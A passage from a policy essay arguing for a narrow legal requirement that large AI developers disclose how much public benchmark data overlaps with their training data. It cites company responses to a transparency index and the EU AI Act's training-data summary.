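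The reasons some companies gave for declining suggest that polite requests have limited effect. One told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy. Another said that such transparency was inappropriate for companies that focus on business customers, although the three highest-scoring companies all have that focus. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure in several of the areas where it is weakest.

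Compulsion would also remove the penalty for going first, because rivals would have to publish their figures too. No voluntary norm can guarantee that.

If disclosure were required, companies might publish the least informative overlap figure they could defend. They might also stop citing public benchmarks and promote their models with private tests that nobody else can examine. A regulator would need staff able to check training data, which few governments have. A small developer that releases a model for free could find the paperwork harder to handle than a large company would.

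A narrow rule could avoid much of this. It would apply only to companies above a certain size that use a public benchmark score to promote a model. For each score, the company would have to publish an overlap figure and its method, or state that it had not measured overlap. It would also have to keep its training records for a few years so that a regulator could investigate a suspicious claim. IBM's answer to the Index, that it had not measured overlap, would comply with this rule if IBM published it next to its scores.

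Legislators could require an overlap figure without defining overlap, leaving the method to a standards body that could revise it as researchers develop better searches. The AI Act already takes this approach to training data, requiring a summary but leaving the template to the AI Office. The AI Office might be able to add a question about benchmarks to that template, since test questions in the training data are part of the content used for training. A company could object that the summary exists mainly to help copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data, so a new law would be harder to challenge.
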